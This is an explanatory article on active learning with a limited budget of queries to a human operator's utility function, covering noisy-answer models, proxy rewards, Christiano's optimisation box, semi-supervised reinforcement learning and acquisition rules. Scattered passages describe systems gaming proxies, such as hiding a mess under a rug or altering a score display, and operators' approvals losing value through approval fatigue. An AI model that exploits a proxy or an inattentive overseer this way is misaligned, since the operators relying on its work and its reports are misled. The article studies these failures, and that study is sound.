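# Active learning with a limited number of queries to a human operator's utility function

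## What are queries to a utility function, and why limit them?

Some AI systems act on behalf of a particular person, the operator, to bring about what that person wants. The system cannot look up what the operator wants, but it can ask. The operator has limited time to answer, so the system will base most of its decisions on what it can infer from a few replies. Active learning with limited queries is the study of how to choose those few questions well. Its mathematics comes from statistics and decision theory. Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety, where the concern is that a capable system will act forcefully on a mistaken idea of what its operator values.

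### The function and its stand-in

A utility function, U for short, gives every outcome a number, and the number is higher the more the operator values the outcome. When the outcome of an act is uncertain, the quantity to compare is expected utility: multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. On the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, a person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Nobody has to carry such numbers around in their head for this to work. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, some utility function reproduces all of those choices, and the choices settle everything about it except where zero lies and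 how large a unit is. So in principle an operator could reveal U just by choosing. (Much of the robotics literature calls the same object a reward function.)

The operator has to be queried because they cannot write U down. Suppose a robot cleans an office. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the true objective for such a robot as something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. The user can do that inspection and report a verdict, but they are judging one particular room and could not turn that judgement into a formula covering all the rooms the robot might leave behind. Any formula they wrote would leave things out, which is why *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even a hand-written reward as one more piece of evidence about the intended one. Better search does not help. *Aligning a toy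 model of optimization* describes a box that can, with little computation, find the best input to any function it is given, but nobody can give it the operator's U.

The system can freely evaluate a proxy, V, which stands in for U and is either learned or given. One proxy is whether there is visible dirt on the floor. Another is whether the user says the room looks clean, which takes a little more effort to find out but tracks the detailed inspection better. A proxy that is trained to predict the operator's judgements is usually called a reward model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes combining a few calls to the true objective with many calls to a proxy, where part of the system's task is to learn when the proxy accurately reflects the true objective. For example, sweeping a mess under the rug hides the dirt, so V is high even though U is low.

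### Four ways to ask

A query is one question to the operator. Four forms cover most of the literature, and they differ in how much an answer reveals.

In a scoring query, the operator rates a result directly, for example from 0 to 10. A careful answer gives the value of U at that one outcome. The weakness of this method is that U has no natural unit, so the operator has to invent a scale and use it consistently over time.

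With a comparison, the operator only has to say which of two outcomes is better. An error-free answer establishes only that U(A) ≥ U(B). Jeon and colleagues observe that if U is a weighted sum of features, this inequality puts a flat boundary through the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. A comparison also gives no information about whatever its two options share. In their illustration, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and the operator compares two paths that both end at the goal. The answer is evidence about the rug but not about whether reaching the goal matters.

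Permission is a yes or no to something the system proposes to do. It is better understood as a comparison with an unstated alternative than as a score with two values. In Jeon and colleagues' analysis of the off switch, an operator who presses it has preferred "what the robot did so far, followed by nothing" to "what the robot was about to do". Similarly, an operator who refuses permission ranks the proposed act below the default, but the refusal doesn't show how far below.

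When the operator demonstrates a task, the system can infer that U is at least as high for the demonstrated behaviour as for every other behaviour open to the operator, which is equivalent to many comparisons. But the system has to guess what those other behaviours were. For example, an operator who took a longer route may dislike the rug on the shorter one, or may not have noticed the shorter one. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) note in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that demonstrations can be very informative but are hard to give, while comparisons are much easier to give but far less informative.

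### Answers with errors in them

Real operators slip, particularly when two options are close. The usual model of this is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on the difference in utility:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

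The coefficient β measures how reliable the operator is. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and at large β the operator nearly always picks the better option. With β = 1, the operator picks the better option 73% of the time if the utility difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to permissions and demonstrations by making the denominator a sum over all the options the operator had. Doubling U while halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish an operator with strong preferences who answers carelessly from one with mild preferences who answers carefully.

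Given the formula, the system learns by Bayes' rule. Let the cleaning robot have two plans: A is quick and disturbs the papers on the desk, B takes an hour longer and leaves them alone. The robot considers two candidate utility functions. (The set of candidates is its hypothesis class.) On the first, the operator prizes order, and B beats A by 2. On the second, the operator prizes speed, and A beats B by 1. The robot starts at even odds and takes β = 1. The operator picks B. An order-lover would do so with probability 0.88, a speed-lover with probability 0.27, so the probability of "order" rises to

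$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77$$

A second, independent answer of the same kind would raise that probability to about 0.91. An infallible operator's first reply would have identified the right candidate, providing one bit of information, while the noisy reply provides about a fifth of a bit. Questions need to be chosen carefully because even a sincere reply provides no information if both candidates predict the same answer with the same probability.

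### Ten questions or two thousand

In passive learning, the system receives labelled cases that it did not choose, typically a random sample, whereas in active learning it picks the cases itself. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the key idea as achieving greater accuracy with fewer labels. An acquisition rule ranks the possible queries and picks the next one, and the simplest such rule is enough here.

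Suppose a robot has a thoroughness setting from 0 to 1. The operator approves of every setting above some point θ and of none below it. The robot tries to find θ, since extra thoroughness takes time. It first asks about 0.5. If the operator approves, θ lies in the lower half, otherwise in the upper half, and the robot next asks about the middle of that half. Each answer halves the interval that contains θ, so after ten answers its width is 1/2¹⁰, just under 0.001.

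If the robot instead receives verdicts on n settings drawn at random, it knows only that θ lies between the highest setting refused and the lowest setting approved. The chance that none of the n settings falls within a distance t above θ is (1 − t)ⁿ, so the average distance from θ to the nearest setting above it is about 1/(n + 1). The same holds below θ, so the expected gap between the two settings is about 2/(n + 1). Narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes about 2,000 verdicts, compared with ten.

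Zhu (2023) states in *Interactive Machine Learning* that learning a threshold to within error ε takes a number of labels proportional to at least 1/ε with passive learning, but only to log(1/ε) with bisection. A robot that can only ask about cases it has come across does nearly as well. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that log₂(m) + 1 requests match what a passive method achieves with m random labels, so twelve requests are as good as 2,048 random labels. Drawing questions from real cases is also more practical because invented ones can confuse the person answering, as Dasgupta points out in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*.

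The example is famous, and it flatters active learning. Three of its assumptions do most of the work.

In one dimension, every answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Dasgupta shows how quickly this can fail, using an example in which m points lie on a circle and the operator approves those on one side of a straight line. The operator might reject all the points, or all but one, and no order of queries can tell these cases apart without going through all m points. Averaged over every way a line can divide the points, the number of queries falls to around log m. For some other classes of hypotheses, even the average stays above m/8.

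The operator in the example also never errs. Suppose approval instead follows the logistic curve with β = 100, so that the operator approves 73% of the time at 0.01 above θ. The most informative question is then the one with a 50% chance of a yes, a standard result that appears in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Even if every question is of that kind, estimating θ with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 400 answers, compared with about 10,000 for random questions. Choosing questions therefore still reduces the number of answers by a factor of 25, but that number no longer grows logarithmically with precision, since ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many answers. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) distinguishes the two cases. If answers stay clearly better than a coin flip right up to the threshold, a careful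 bisection still needs a roughly logarithmic number of them. If they approach a coin flip at the threshold, as the logistic curve implies, the guaranteed bound on the number of answers grows as a power of 1/ε.

The last assumption, that the hypothesis class contains the truth, is probably the most worrying. Suppose the operator approves of settings from 0.3 to 0.8, because above 0.8 the robot scrubs the varnish off the desks. Using bisection, the robot asks about 0.5 (yes), 0.25 (no), 0.375 (yes), and so on, closing in on 0.3 without ever asking about a setting above 0.5. It ends up with a precise estimate of the threshold, but is also confident that 0.95 is fine. Of 2,000 verdicts on random settings, about 400 would have been for settings above 0.8, and all of those would have been refusals. Bisection needed only ten questions because it didn't check the class's assumption that every setting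 above the threshold is acceptable.

### Why answers are scarce

The most obvious constraint is time. If each verdict takes two hours of inspection and training runs through 100,000 episodes, labelling them all would take one person about 100 working years. Even quick labels add up. According to Zhu, labelling ImageNet's roughly 15 million images took 48,940 paid annotators more than two years. That work could be shared because anyone can recognise a dog, but an operator can't share the work of answering these queries because only the operator can say what they want.

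A human operator's attention runs out before their time does. People cannot attend to every feature of a task at once, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature its own β in the comparison formula. A feature with β = 0 has no effect on the answer. In the study, twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, answering ten comparisons per task. When the robot told them which feature it was unsure about, it recovered their goals better and they reported a lighter workload. Even easy questions take effort to answer, however. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of twelve other people who had taught by moving a robot's arm. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, 3.8 against 31.7. Without physical demand, the ratings were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for moving the arm,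 too close to tell apart in groups of that size.

Frequent queries also make the answers less reliable. Anthropic designed its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but this is weak evidence of inattention because most of the commands were presumably harmless. In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing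 for fewer prompts, so the experiment may understate how often real users would refuse, but these factors don't explain the decline as easily.

Bayes' rule shows how much that decline reduces the information in an approval. Suppose the system puts the chance that a command is dangerous at 1%, and the operator approves every harmless one. A yes from someone who catches 17% of dangerous commands lowers the chance to 0.83%. After fifty prompts, a yes lowers it only to 0.95%, so the approval is barely worth asking for. Operators also lose patience with prompts, and 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

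Theorists represent this scarcity either as a fixed budget of k queries or as a penalty c per query, which the system subtracts from the utility it achieves. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* takes the second kind of approach. It weighs the effort and time of questioning against the quality of the decision, because some parts of a utility function hardly affect what one should do. The two models lead to different behaviour. On the dial, suppose each unit of remaining gap lowers the operator's utility by one unit. With a budget of ten, the robot asks ten questions, since leaving one unused gains nothing. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, it stops after six, because the sixth shrinks the gap by about 0.016 and the seventh would shrink it by only about 0.008. Neither model, in its plain form, allows for an operator whose fiftieth answer is worth less than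 the first.

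## What does a maximiser with a few queries tell us about an AI asking its operator?

Whether the system has a fixed number of queries or incurs a penalty for each one, the simplest assumption about how it uses the operator's answers is that it searches perfectly, meaning it can find the maximum of any function it can compute. Search then takes almost no effort, and any remaining errors come from what the system does not know about U. This is a crude but useful model of a fast AI with a slow operator.

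### A box that finds the best input

Paul Christiano described such a searcher in 2019, in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*. A magic box, Opt, takes a program U that gives a number to every string of n bits, and returns the string with the highest number:

$$\mathrm{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} U(x)$$

Using the box takes as much computation as evaluating U n times, while trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations. For strings of 100 bits, that is 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰. Christiano agreed with a reader that no such box is possible in general, since the worst case needs something like 2ⁿ evaluations. The model is meant for exploring what one could safely do with the box if one had it.

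A string can encode a program as well as a plan, and Christiano uses this to build an AI. Opt first finds a program M that predicts the data from a large set of sensors, one of which is a reward channel. Then it finds a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. Neither step refers to what the operator wants, and given a long enough horizon, π may well gather influence over the world, because influence helps to secure the reward.

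Writing the operator into U would not fix this, because Opt accepts only programs and the operator isn't one. Even if the rules allowed an evaluation of U to include a phone call to the operator, the time stipulated for Opt would not carry over to a person who gives verdicts one at a time. At two hours per verdict and n = 1,000, that time would be 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. But if only one string is any good, and the operator says only whether a given string is the one, the operator has to inspect half of all the strings on average. A thousand verdicts would cover about a tenth of a percent of the strings in a 20-bit problem.

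A program that predicts the operator's verdicts would fit into the box, but it is a proxy, V. Opt will return the string where V is highest, and V may be badly wrong about that string. Arbital's *The steering problem* describes the same difficulty for an AI that has to run an academic conference. Evaluating the conference thoroughly would add greatly to its cost, but if the evaluation is superficial, the AI would produce a conference that does well on superficial measures.

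Christiano's post does not give the box a budget of questions to ask a person. In the closest proposal, people ask the questions. Opt would find a second policy, π⁺, whose answers reflect everything π knows, so people could ask it what it would be best to do. This requires an objective that rewards good answers and an argument that some suitable π⁺ is only slightly more complicated than π. Christiano offers this as a hope, and says a proof that the problem has no solution would also be valuable.

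The query model keeps the perfect search and adds the operator. The system has a program V and can ask the operator for the exact value of U on up to k strings. Between answers, it can run Opt as often as it likes on V, on a revised estimate of U, or on a program that rates possible questions. After the queries, it must commit to one string.

Stuart Armstrong works through the case with no queries, k = 0, in *All I know is Goodhart*. If the system considers every possible value of the proxy's error, W = U − V, exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out in the expectation, and the plan with the highest expected U is the plan with the highest V. So a system can be sure that its proxy is wrong and still have no reason to act differently. It needs to know something about how the proxy is wrong, and asking the operator is one way to find out.

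### Five plans, and then a thousand

Suppose the system has five plans to choose from.

| Plan | Proxy score V | True value U |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −100 |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 6 |

The system uses V as its best estimate for any plan the operator hasn't scored. It asks about the plans in order, highest V first, and then carries out the plan it believes to be best. With no queries, it carries out A and gets −100. With one query, it learns that A is worth −100, so it carries out B and gets 5. With two, it also learns that B is worth only 5, so it carries out C and gets 8. A third query would only confirm the choice of C.

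The first answer improves the outcome by 105 and the second by 3, so nearly all of the benefit comes from checking the plan the system was about to carry out. If the system picked its one question at random, it would ask about some other plan four times out of five and carry out A anyway, and its average outcome would be −79. Even a question about C, the best plan of the five, would be useless on its own, because the system would learn that C is worth 8 and still expect 10 from A.

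The example also favours the system because the proxy score V is never lower than the true value U. Once the operator has confirmed that C is worth 8, the system can safely stop, because the remaining plans have proxy scores of only 7 and 6. If there were a sixth plan with a proxy score of 5 and a true value of 50, the system would stop at the same place without asking about it. Asking from the top down catches plans that the proxy overrates but doesn't help find the ones it underrates.

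Now suppose that the 1,000 plans with the highest proxy scores all sweep the mess under the rug, that each is worth −100, and that the system treats each answer as a fact about one plan only. After 999 queries it has ruled out 999 plans, and it carries out the thousandth. Far more than 1,000 plans can share a flaw. If the flaw depends on 10 bits of a 100-bit plan, 2⁹⁰ plans share it, or about 10²⁷. A perfect search will tend to pick one of these plans if the flaw is what raises V, as sweeping the mess under the rug does when V measures visible dirt.

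The way out is to generalise from the answers. Say the system gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that the operator gives −100 to any plan that hides a mess, and that otherwise only one plan in a thousand would get such a score. A single score of −100 then raises the hypothesis to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.99$$

and all the other plans of that kind drop down the list together. One question has done the work of a thousand, but only because the hypothesis class already contained the right idea. Had the system never considered hidden messes, the answer would have looked like a quirk of plan number one.

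How much can one piece of bad news about a proxy teach a system that has no particular hypothesis about the flaw? Armstrong's post is more hopeful about this than the thousand plans would suggest. Suppose the system learns only that maximising V turns out worse for U than some default policy π₀ would. Writing π_V for the policy that maximises V, and substituting U = V + W, this means

$$E[W \mid \pi_0] - E[W \mid \pi_V] \;>\; E[V \mid \pi_V] - E[V \mid \pi_0] \;\ge\; 0$$

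The system discards every error function that violates the inequality. The remaining ones no longer cancel out, so the system maximises V plus their average and moves away from π_V. The better it is at raising V, the larger the right-hand side becomes, and the more candidates the inequality excludes. A commenter objected that this relies heavily on a single bit of information. Unless W has some known structure, the system will find a very different policy that also scores extremely well on V, and the error at π_V gives no information about the error there. That objection seems correct, and it is the same problem as with the thousand plans. Armstrong concludes that finding a good U will take further information.

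In some settings, a few answers do help a lot. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a world of limited resources in which a person cares about L attributes and the system's reward covers only some of them. Under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. Another commenter on Armstrong's post gives a small example of how this happens. Let U = x + 2y be the true utility and V = x the proxy, where x and y draw on a shared pool, so x + y can be at most 20. The world starts at x = 2 and y = 10, with U = 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the rest of the pool and raises U to 30. After that, each extra unit of x takes away a unit of y, so at x = 20 U has fallen to 20, lower than at the start, although V has risen throughout.

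*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate this kind of turning point beforehand, and that optimisation should therefore be limited. In the example, though, three scores would be enough to show that a turning point exists. The operator would score the states at x = 2, 10 and 20 as 22, 30 and 20 respectively. A system that kept asking as it increased x could stop near the peak without ever learning about y.

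### Fifty answers and a steep slope

In practice, a system generalises by fitting V to the answers it has and using the fitted function to estimate the rest. Scott Garrabrant asked whether it matters how an input with a high score on such a proxy was found. Suppose two inputs have the same V, but one came from a random sample and the other from gradient descent, a search that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the score fastest. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran an experiment in response to his question of whether the two should be expected to have the same true value.

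For U, the two used a neural network with three hidden layers of ten units, first trained on random data because untrained networks came out too smooth. For V, the proxy, they trained a second network of the same shape on the values of U at 50 random points. In this report's terms, V learned from 50 scoring queries that it did not choose. They then drew a million random points and ran 50 steps of gradient search on V from each. Within narrow bands of V, they compared the U values of the random points with those of the points the search reached. They ran the whole experiment ten times and averaged the results.

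At the same proxy score, the searched points fairly consistently had lower true values than the random ones. When Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen instead trained V to match the slope of U at the sampled points rather than its value, the searched points had higher true values than the random ones. They also tried a cruder search that kept the best of 100 random points. Within a band of equal V, it did exactly as well as plain sampling, as one would expect from a search that uses only a point's score.

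A likely explanation is that gradient search follows the slope of V, and fifty values fix the height of V at fifty points but leave the slope between them largely to chance. Ten small random networks are limited evidence, and the second proxy had richer data, since a slope consists of one number for every input dimension. But the reversal suggests that the kind of answer matters as well as the number of answers. An operator can't state a slope, but can often say whether a small change would make a plan better, which is a comparison between two neighbouring plans.

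### Seeing the reward only now and then

Opt makes one choice, whereas an AI in training makes millions, and its proxy changes as it learns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a model for this case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of its episodes, or of the moments within them, but all of them count towards its performance. The visible rewards may be a random subset. In the active variant, which the paper describes as the most interesting, the agent requests the reward where seeing it would be most useful.

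The obvious baseline is to learn only from the episodes where the reward is shown, which the paper expects to be very slow. The challenge is to do nearly as well as if every reward had been visible. The paper suggests a simple test, balancing a pole on a cart with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes. A harder one is an Atari game in which the agent can read the score off the screen but might also be able to alter the display without altering the real score. The paper also hopes that rare but reliable evaluations would encourage the agent to be open. Hiding a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a less reliable guide to the real reward, so an agent that relies on that reaction for readily available feedback has a reason not to hide the mess.

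Training language models on mathematics problems is now a large-scale version of this setting, with each problem as an episode. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the correct answers to only 20% of the problems. For the rest, they used the most common answer among the model's own attempts as the label, a proxy that requires no queries. When trained on that proxy alone, the models improved for a while and then got rapidly worse, because every wrong majority answer that the training rewarded became more common in the next round. Adding the true answers to a random fifth of the problems was not enough to prevent this. A model with 4 billion parameters then averaged 32.2% on six sets of test problems, compared with 32.0% after training on no true answers and 41.1% after training on all of them.

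More surprisingly, models trained only on the fifth of problems with true answers, supposedly the slow baseline, did better than models that also used majority answers for the other four fifths. Wang and colleagues' method predicts which majority answers are reliable and keeps those. Among the doubtful ones, it obtains the true answer where the error would mislead training most and discards the rest. This brought the average to 37.1%. In the five-plan example, the system relies on V wherever it hasn't asked, and this seems to cause the damage.

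In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much the same when the system did not choose which problems were labelled. Simply adding 3,000 unlabelled problems to 1,000 labelled ones gained 0.6 percentage points. They then admitted an unlabelled problem only if the model's apparent success rate on it changed during training as it did on labelled problems. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, this method beat training on 45,000 labelled ones. *TraPO* used the true answers partly to judge when to trust the proxy, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed nine years earlier. However, an answer key is much more reliable than a human operator, and it isn't clear how much of the saving in labels would remain if a person's preferences replaced it.

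There is also a limit to what answers about U can do. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study an agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can have a few of the rewards in it filled in. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features, then with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_b) \;\le\; \Gamma + \frac{2\alpha_b}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{E_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sigma_b^2\right]}$$

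Here J is the total reward that a policy earns, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ, π* is the best policy, and π_b is the policy learned after b labels. σ_b is the uncertainty about the reward in a given situation, averaged over the situations that π* would visit, and α_b is a scaling factor. Γ depends only on the record. Labels shrink the second term but not Γ, so a system that doesn't know what its actions lead to cannot make up for it by asking what the operator likes. This problem doesn't arise in the five-plan example, because there the system knows exactly what every plan does. The bound also does not include uncertainty about situations that the best policy never enters, so much ignorance about U may be harmless.

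The two models differ in when the system gets its answer, and for a plan like A that difference is worth 105 units. The query model lets the system ask about a plan before carrying it out. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent usually learns the reward for something it has already done. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent incurs a penalty c each time it looks at a reward, and it can look only at the reward for its current action. It would have to carry out A to discover that A is a disaster. In DeepMind's ReQueST method (2019), a user scores hypothetical behaviour before the agent acts. In a simple navigation task, the agent learned where a trap was and steered around it, while the methods that DeepMind compared it with never learned about the trap. When some outcomes are irreversible, a query about a plan is the better model of what an operator would want.

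### From the model to a conversation

Suppose an AI agent is organising that academic conference and may ask its operator ten questions. The model's oracle is a function that returns U, whereas the operator is a person who reports an opinion. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a personal sense of beauty, which nobody can observe directly. Even the person who has it can only say how beautiful a finite number of things seem. The operator's answer is therefore a measurement of U and, strictly speaking, a second proxy. It is probably a much better proxy than V, but a system that maximised it hard enough could exploit its errors too.

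The budget, k, is the same whatever the questions are. A real operator spends ten seconds on a choice between two menus and an afternoon on a draft programme, and may be asleep when the hotel needs a reply. *Active Reinforcement Learning* notes both problems and, for the first, suggests a cost that varies with the situation. The number of systems also matters. Arbital describes a scenario with a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion machines. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, each machine gets two hours of attention a year in the first case and about seven seconds in the second, so ten questions per conference is a generous budget.

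The model is too pessimistic about the operator's answers, because each one gives only the value of U at one point. An operator who rejects a venue will often explain why, for example that half the members use wheelchairs and the hotel has no lift. That explanation rules out every venue with the same defect, including ones the system hasn't found yet, and it can introduce a consideration that was missing from the hypothesis class. A system that understands reasons could avoid the thousand flawed plans after one question, whereas a system that receives only scores has to guess what they have in common.

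The model also assumes that U is fixed, with a definite value for every plan before anyone asks, so asking the same question twice would be a waste. But the operator may have no view about parallel sessions until the question comes up, or may care most about attendance in March and about the budget in June. This hardly matters for a task that takes an afternoon, but over a year old answers become outdated, and some of the limited queries have to be used to ask again.

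Another assumption is that the operator's answers are correct. This would do little harm if errors fell mainly on close calls, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. An operator might then sometimes rank B above C, but would practically never rank A above anything else. But people also make large mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the plainly dangerous commands. Further problems arise if the operator's answers depend on how the system asks the question.

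Finally, the operator has to understand the question. In Christiano's model, the operator judges a string of bits, possibly a program, and no one can tell what such a string is worth by looking at it. Arbital compares the overseer of a very capable system to a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. Someone or something must translate the plan into consequences that the operator can judge, and for a complicated plan that will usually be the system itself. Christiano's π⁺ would help here, since it would let the operator ask what a plan leads to before scoring it. Without something like it, the description of a plan to hide a mess under a rug can omit the rug, and the operator will sincerely score a plan that nobody is going to carry out.

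## Which questions should the system ask?

An acquisition rule scores questions before the operator answers them. To do this, it uses the system's current probability for each candidate utility function u and a formula, such as Bradley–Terry, for P(a | u), the probability that an operator with utility function u would give answer a. Averaging P(a | u) over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, gives P̄(a), the system's overall prediction of the answer. Acquisition rules use these probabilities in different ways and can select very different questions.

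### Asking where the answer is hardest to predict

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, to a 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale. The system asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict. For a yes-or-no question, that is the one where P̄(yes) is closest to 0.5. In general, entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is:

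$$H(a) = -\sum_a \bar P(a)\,\log_2 \bar P(a)$$

The entropy of an answer is 1 bit if it is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip and 0 if the system already knows it. On the thoroughness dial, where the operator never errs, uncertainty sampling amounts to bisection.

Uncertainty sampling goes wrong when answers are noisy. A system may fail to predict an answer because it doesn't know what the operator values, or because the operator has no view and will answer at random, and uncertainty sampling does not distinguish between the two. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) mentions demonstrations in which a learner kept returning to borderline or noisy cases for this reason. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a grid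 world with a jail square that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally pointless, so a demonstrator picks one at random, and the choice stays unpredictable however much the system has learned. An earlier method, which scored starting points by how unpredictable the demonstrator's actions would be, could request demonstrations from the jail forever.

Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, looks like an improvement. Before the final rescaling in Bayes' rule, the candidates' probabilities add up to only P̄(a), so answer a has removed 1 − P̄(a) of the probability. Averaged over the possible answers, the amount removed is

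$$1 - \sum_a \bar P(a)^2$$

With two options, the volume removal score equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the operator chooses the first option. The score is highest at p = 0.5, so volume removal ranks two-option questions in the same order as uncertainty sampling.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives its highest possible score, 1 − 1/K, to a question with K identical options. The operator picks each option with probability 1/K whatever they value, so the answer provides no information. Near-identical options score almost as high. In the paper's example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the operator prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range in half, but nobody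 could see the difference between those speeds. Bıyık and colleagues observe that volume removal has worked well in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tends to get stuck at a more useful one.

The system can also measure uncertainty by training a committee of reward models on the same answers and asking about cases on which they disagree. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) scores a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that predict the first option will win. This score ignores how confident each model is. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the models put the first option's chance of winning at 51% and half at 49%, and also if they put it at 95% and 5%. The variance of the predicted probabilities is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

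*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an influential early demonstration of learning from human comparisons, used disagreement within a committee to select pairs of video clips. It described this rule as a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

### Subtracting the operator's own uncertainty

Information gain takes the score from uncertainty sampling and subtracts how unsure the operator would be:

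$$\mathrm{IG} = H(a) - \sum_u P(u)\,H(a \mid u)$$

In the cleaning robot example, the operator is equally likely to prize order or speed. An operator who prizes order picks plan B over plan A with probability 0.88, and one who prizes speed does so with probability 0.27. The overall probability of plan B is therefore 0.57, and the entropy of the answer is 0.98 bits. For an operator with a known priority, the entropy is 0.53 bits if that priority is order and 0.84 bits if it is speed, an average of 0.68. The information gain is the difference, 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. The gain would rise to 0.87 bits if the robot offered two plans that differed by 4 units of utility for either kind of operator, in opposite directions, because both would then choose the plan they prefer 98% of the time.

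This quantity is also the expected fall in entropy over the candidates, which is how the idea originally arose. Houlsby and colleagues prefer the version above because it takes less computation. To calculate the fall directly, a system with 1,000 possible yes-or-no questions would have to work out 2,000 updated beliefs, one for each answer to each question. With the version above, it only has to predict answers from its current belief. They describe the rule as selecting questions for which individual candidates give confident but conflicting predictions.

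Some committee methods mistakenly choose the question with the highest average entropy across the models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this average measures the noise in the human's answers, not the system's uncertainty about the utility function. Information gain subtracts this average.

This subtraction is also why information gain tends to produce questions that people can answer. Identical options now have the lowest possible score, zero, because the operator's uncertainty is as large as the robot's. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which was which. They rated the questions from information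 gain as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the system had learned from those questions, so making the questions easier did not make the learning worse. However, the robot estimates how easy a question is from its formula for human choice, and this estimate can be wrong. Two plans can differ greatly in utility and still be hard to compare, for instance if they differ in ten respects at once.

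### A matter of taste and a deletion

None of these scores depends on what the system will do with the answer. Suppose the agent organising the academic conference has one query left and two possible questions. Question A is whether the badges should be blue or green. The agent has no idea which the operator prefers, and choosing correctly is worth 1. Question B is whether it may delete an old folder of files to make room. The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the deletion being acceptable. An acceptable deletion is worth 10, an unacceptable one is worth −50, and leaving the folder alone is worth 0. Assume the operator always answers correctly.

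The answer to A carries 1 bit of information, and the answer to B only 0.47, because the agent can already predict it fairly well. Value of information compares the expected utility of deciding after the answer with that of deciding now:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_a \bar P(a)\,\max_x E[U(x)\mid a] \;-\; \max_x E[U(x)]$$

Here x ranges over the agent's possible actions. For the badges, guessing is worth 0.5 on average and knowing is worth 1, so the value of A is 0.5. For the folder, deleting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than leaving it alone. If the agent asks, it deletes the folder only if the answer is yes, which is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The value of B is therefore 9 − 4 = 5, ten times that of A.

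| Rule | Score of A (badges) | Score of B (deletion) | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | A |
| Committee disagreement | 0.25 | 0.09 | A |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.18 | A |
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | A |
| Value of information (utility) | 0.5 | 5 | B |

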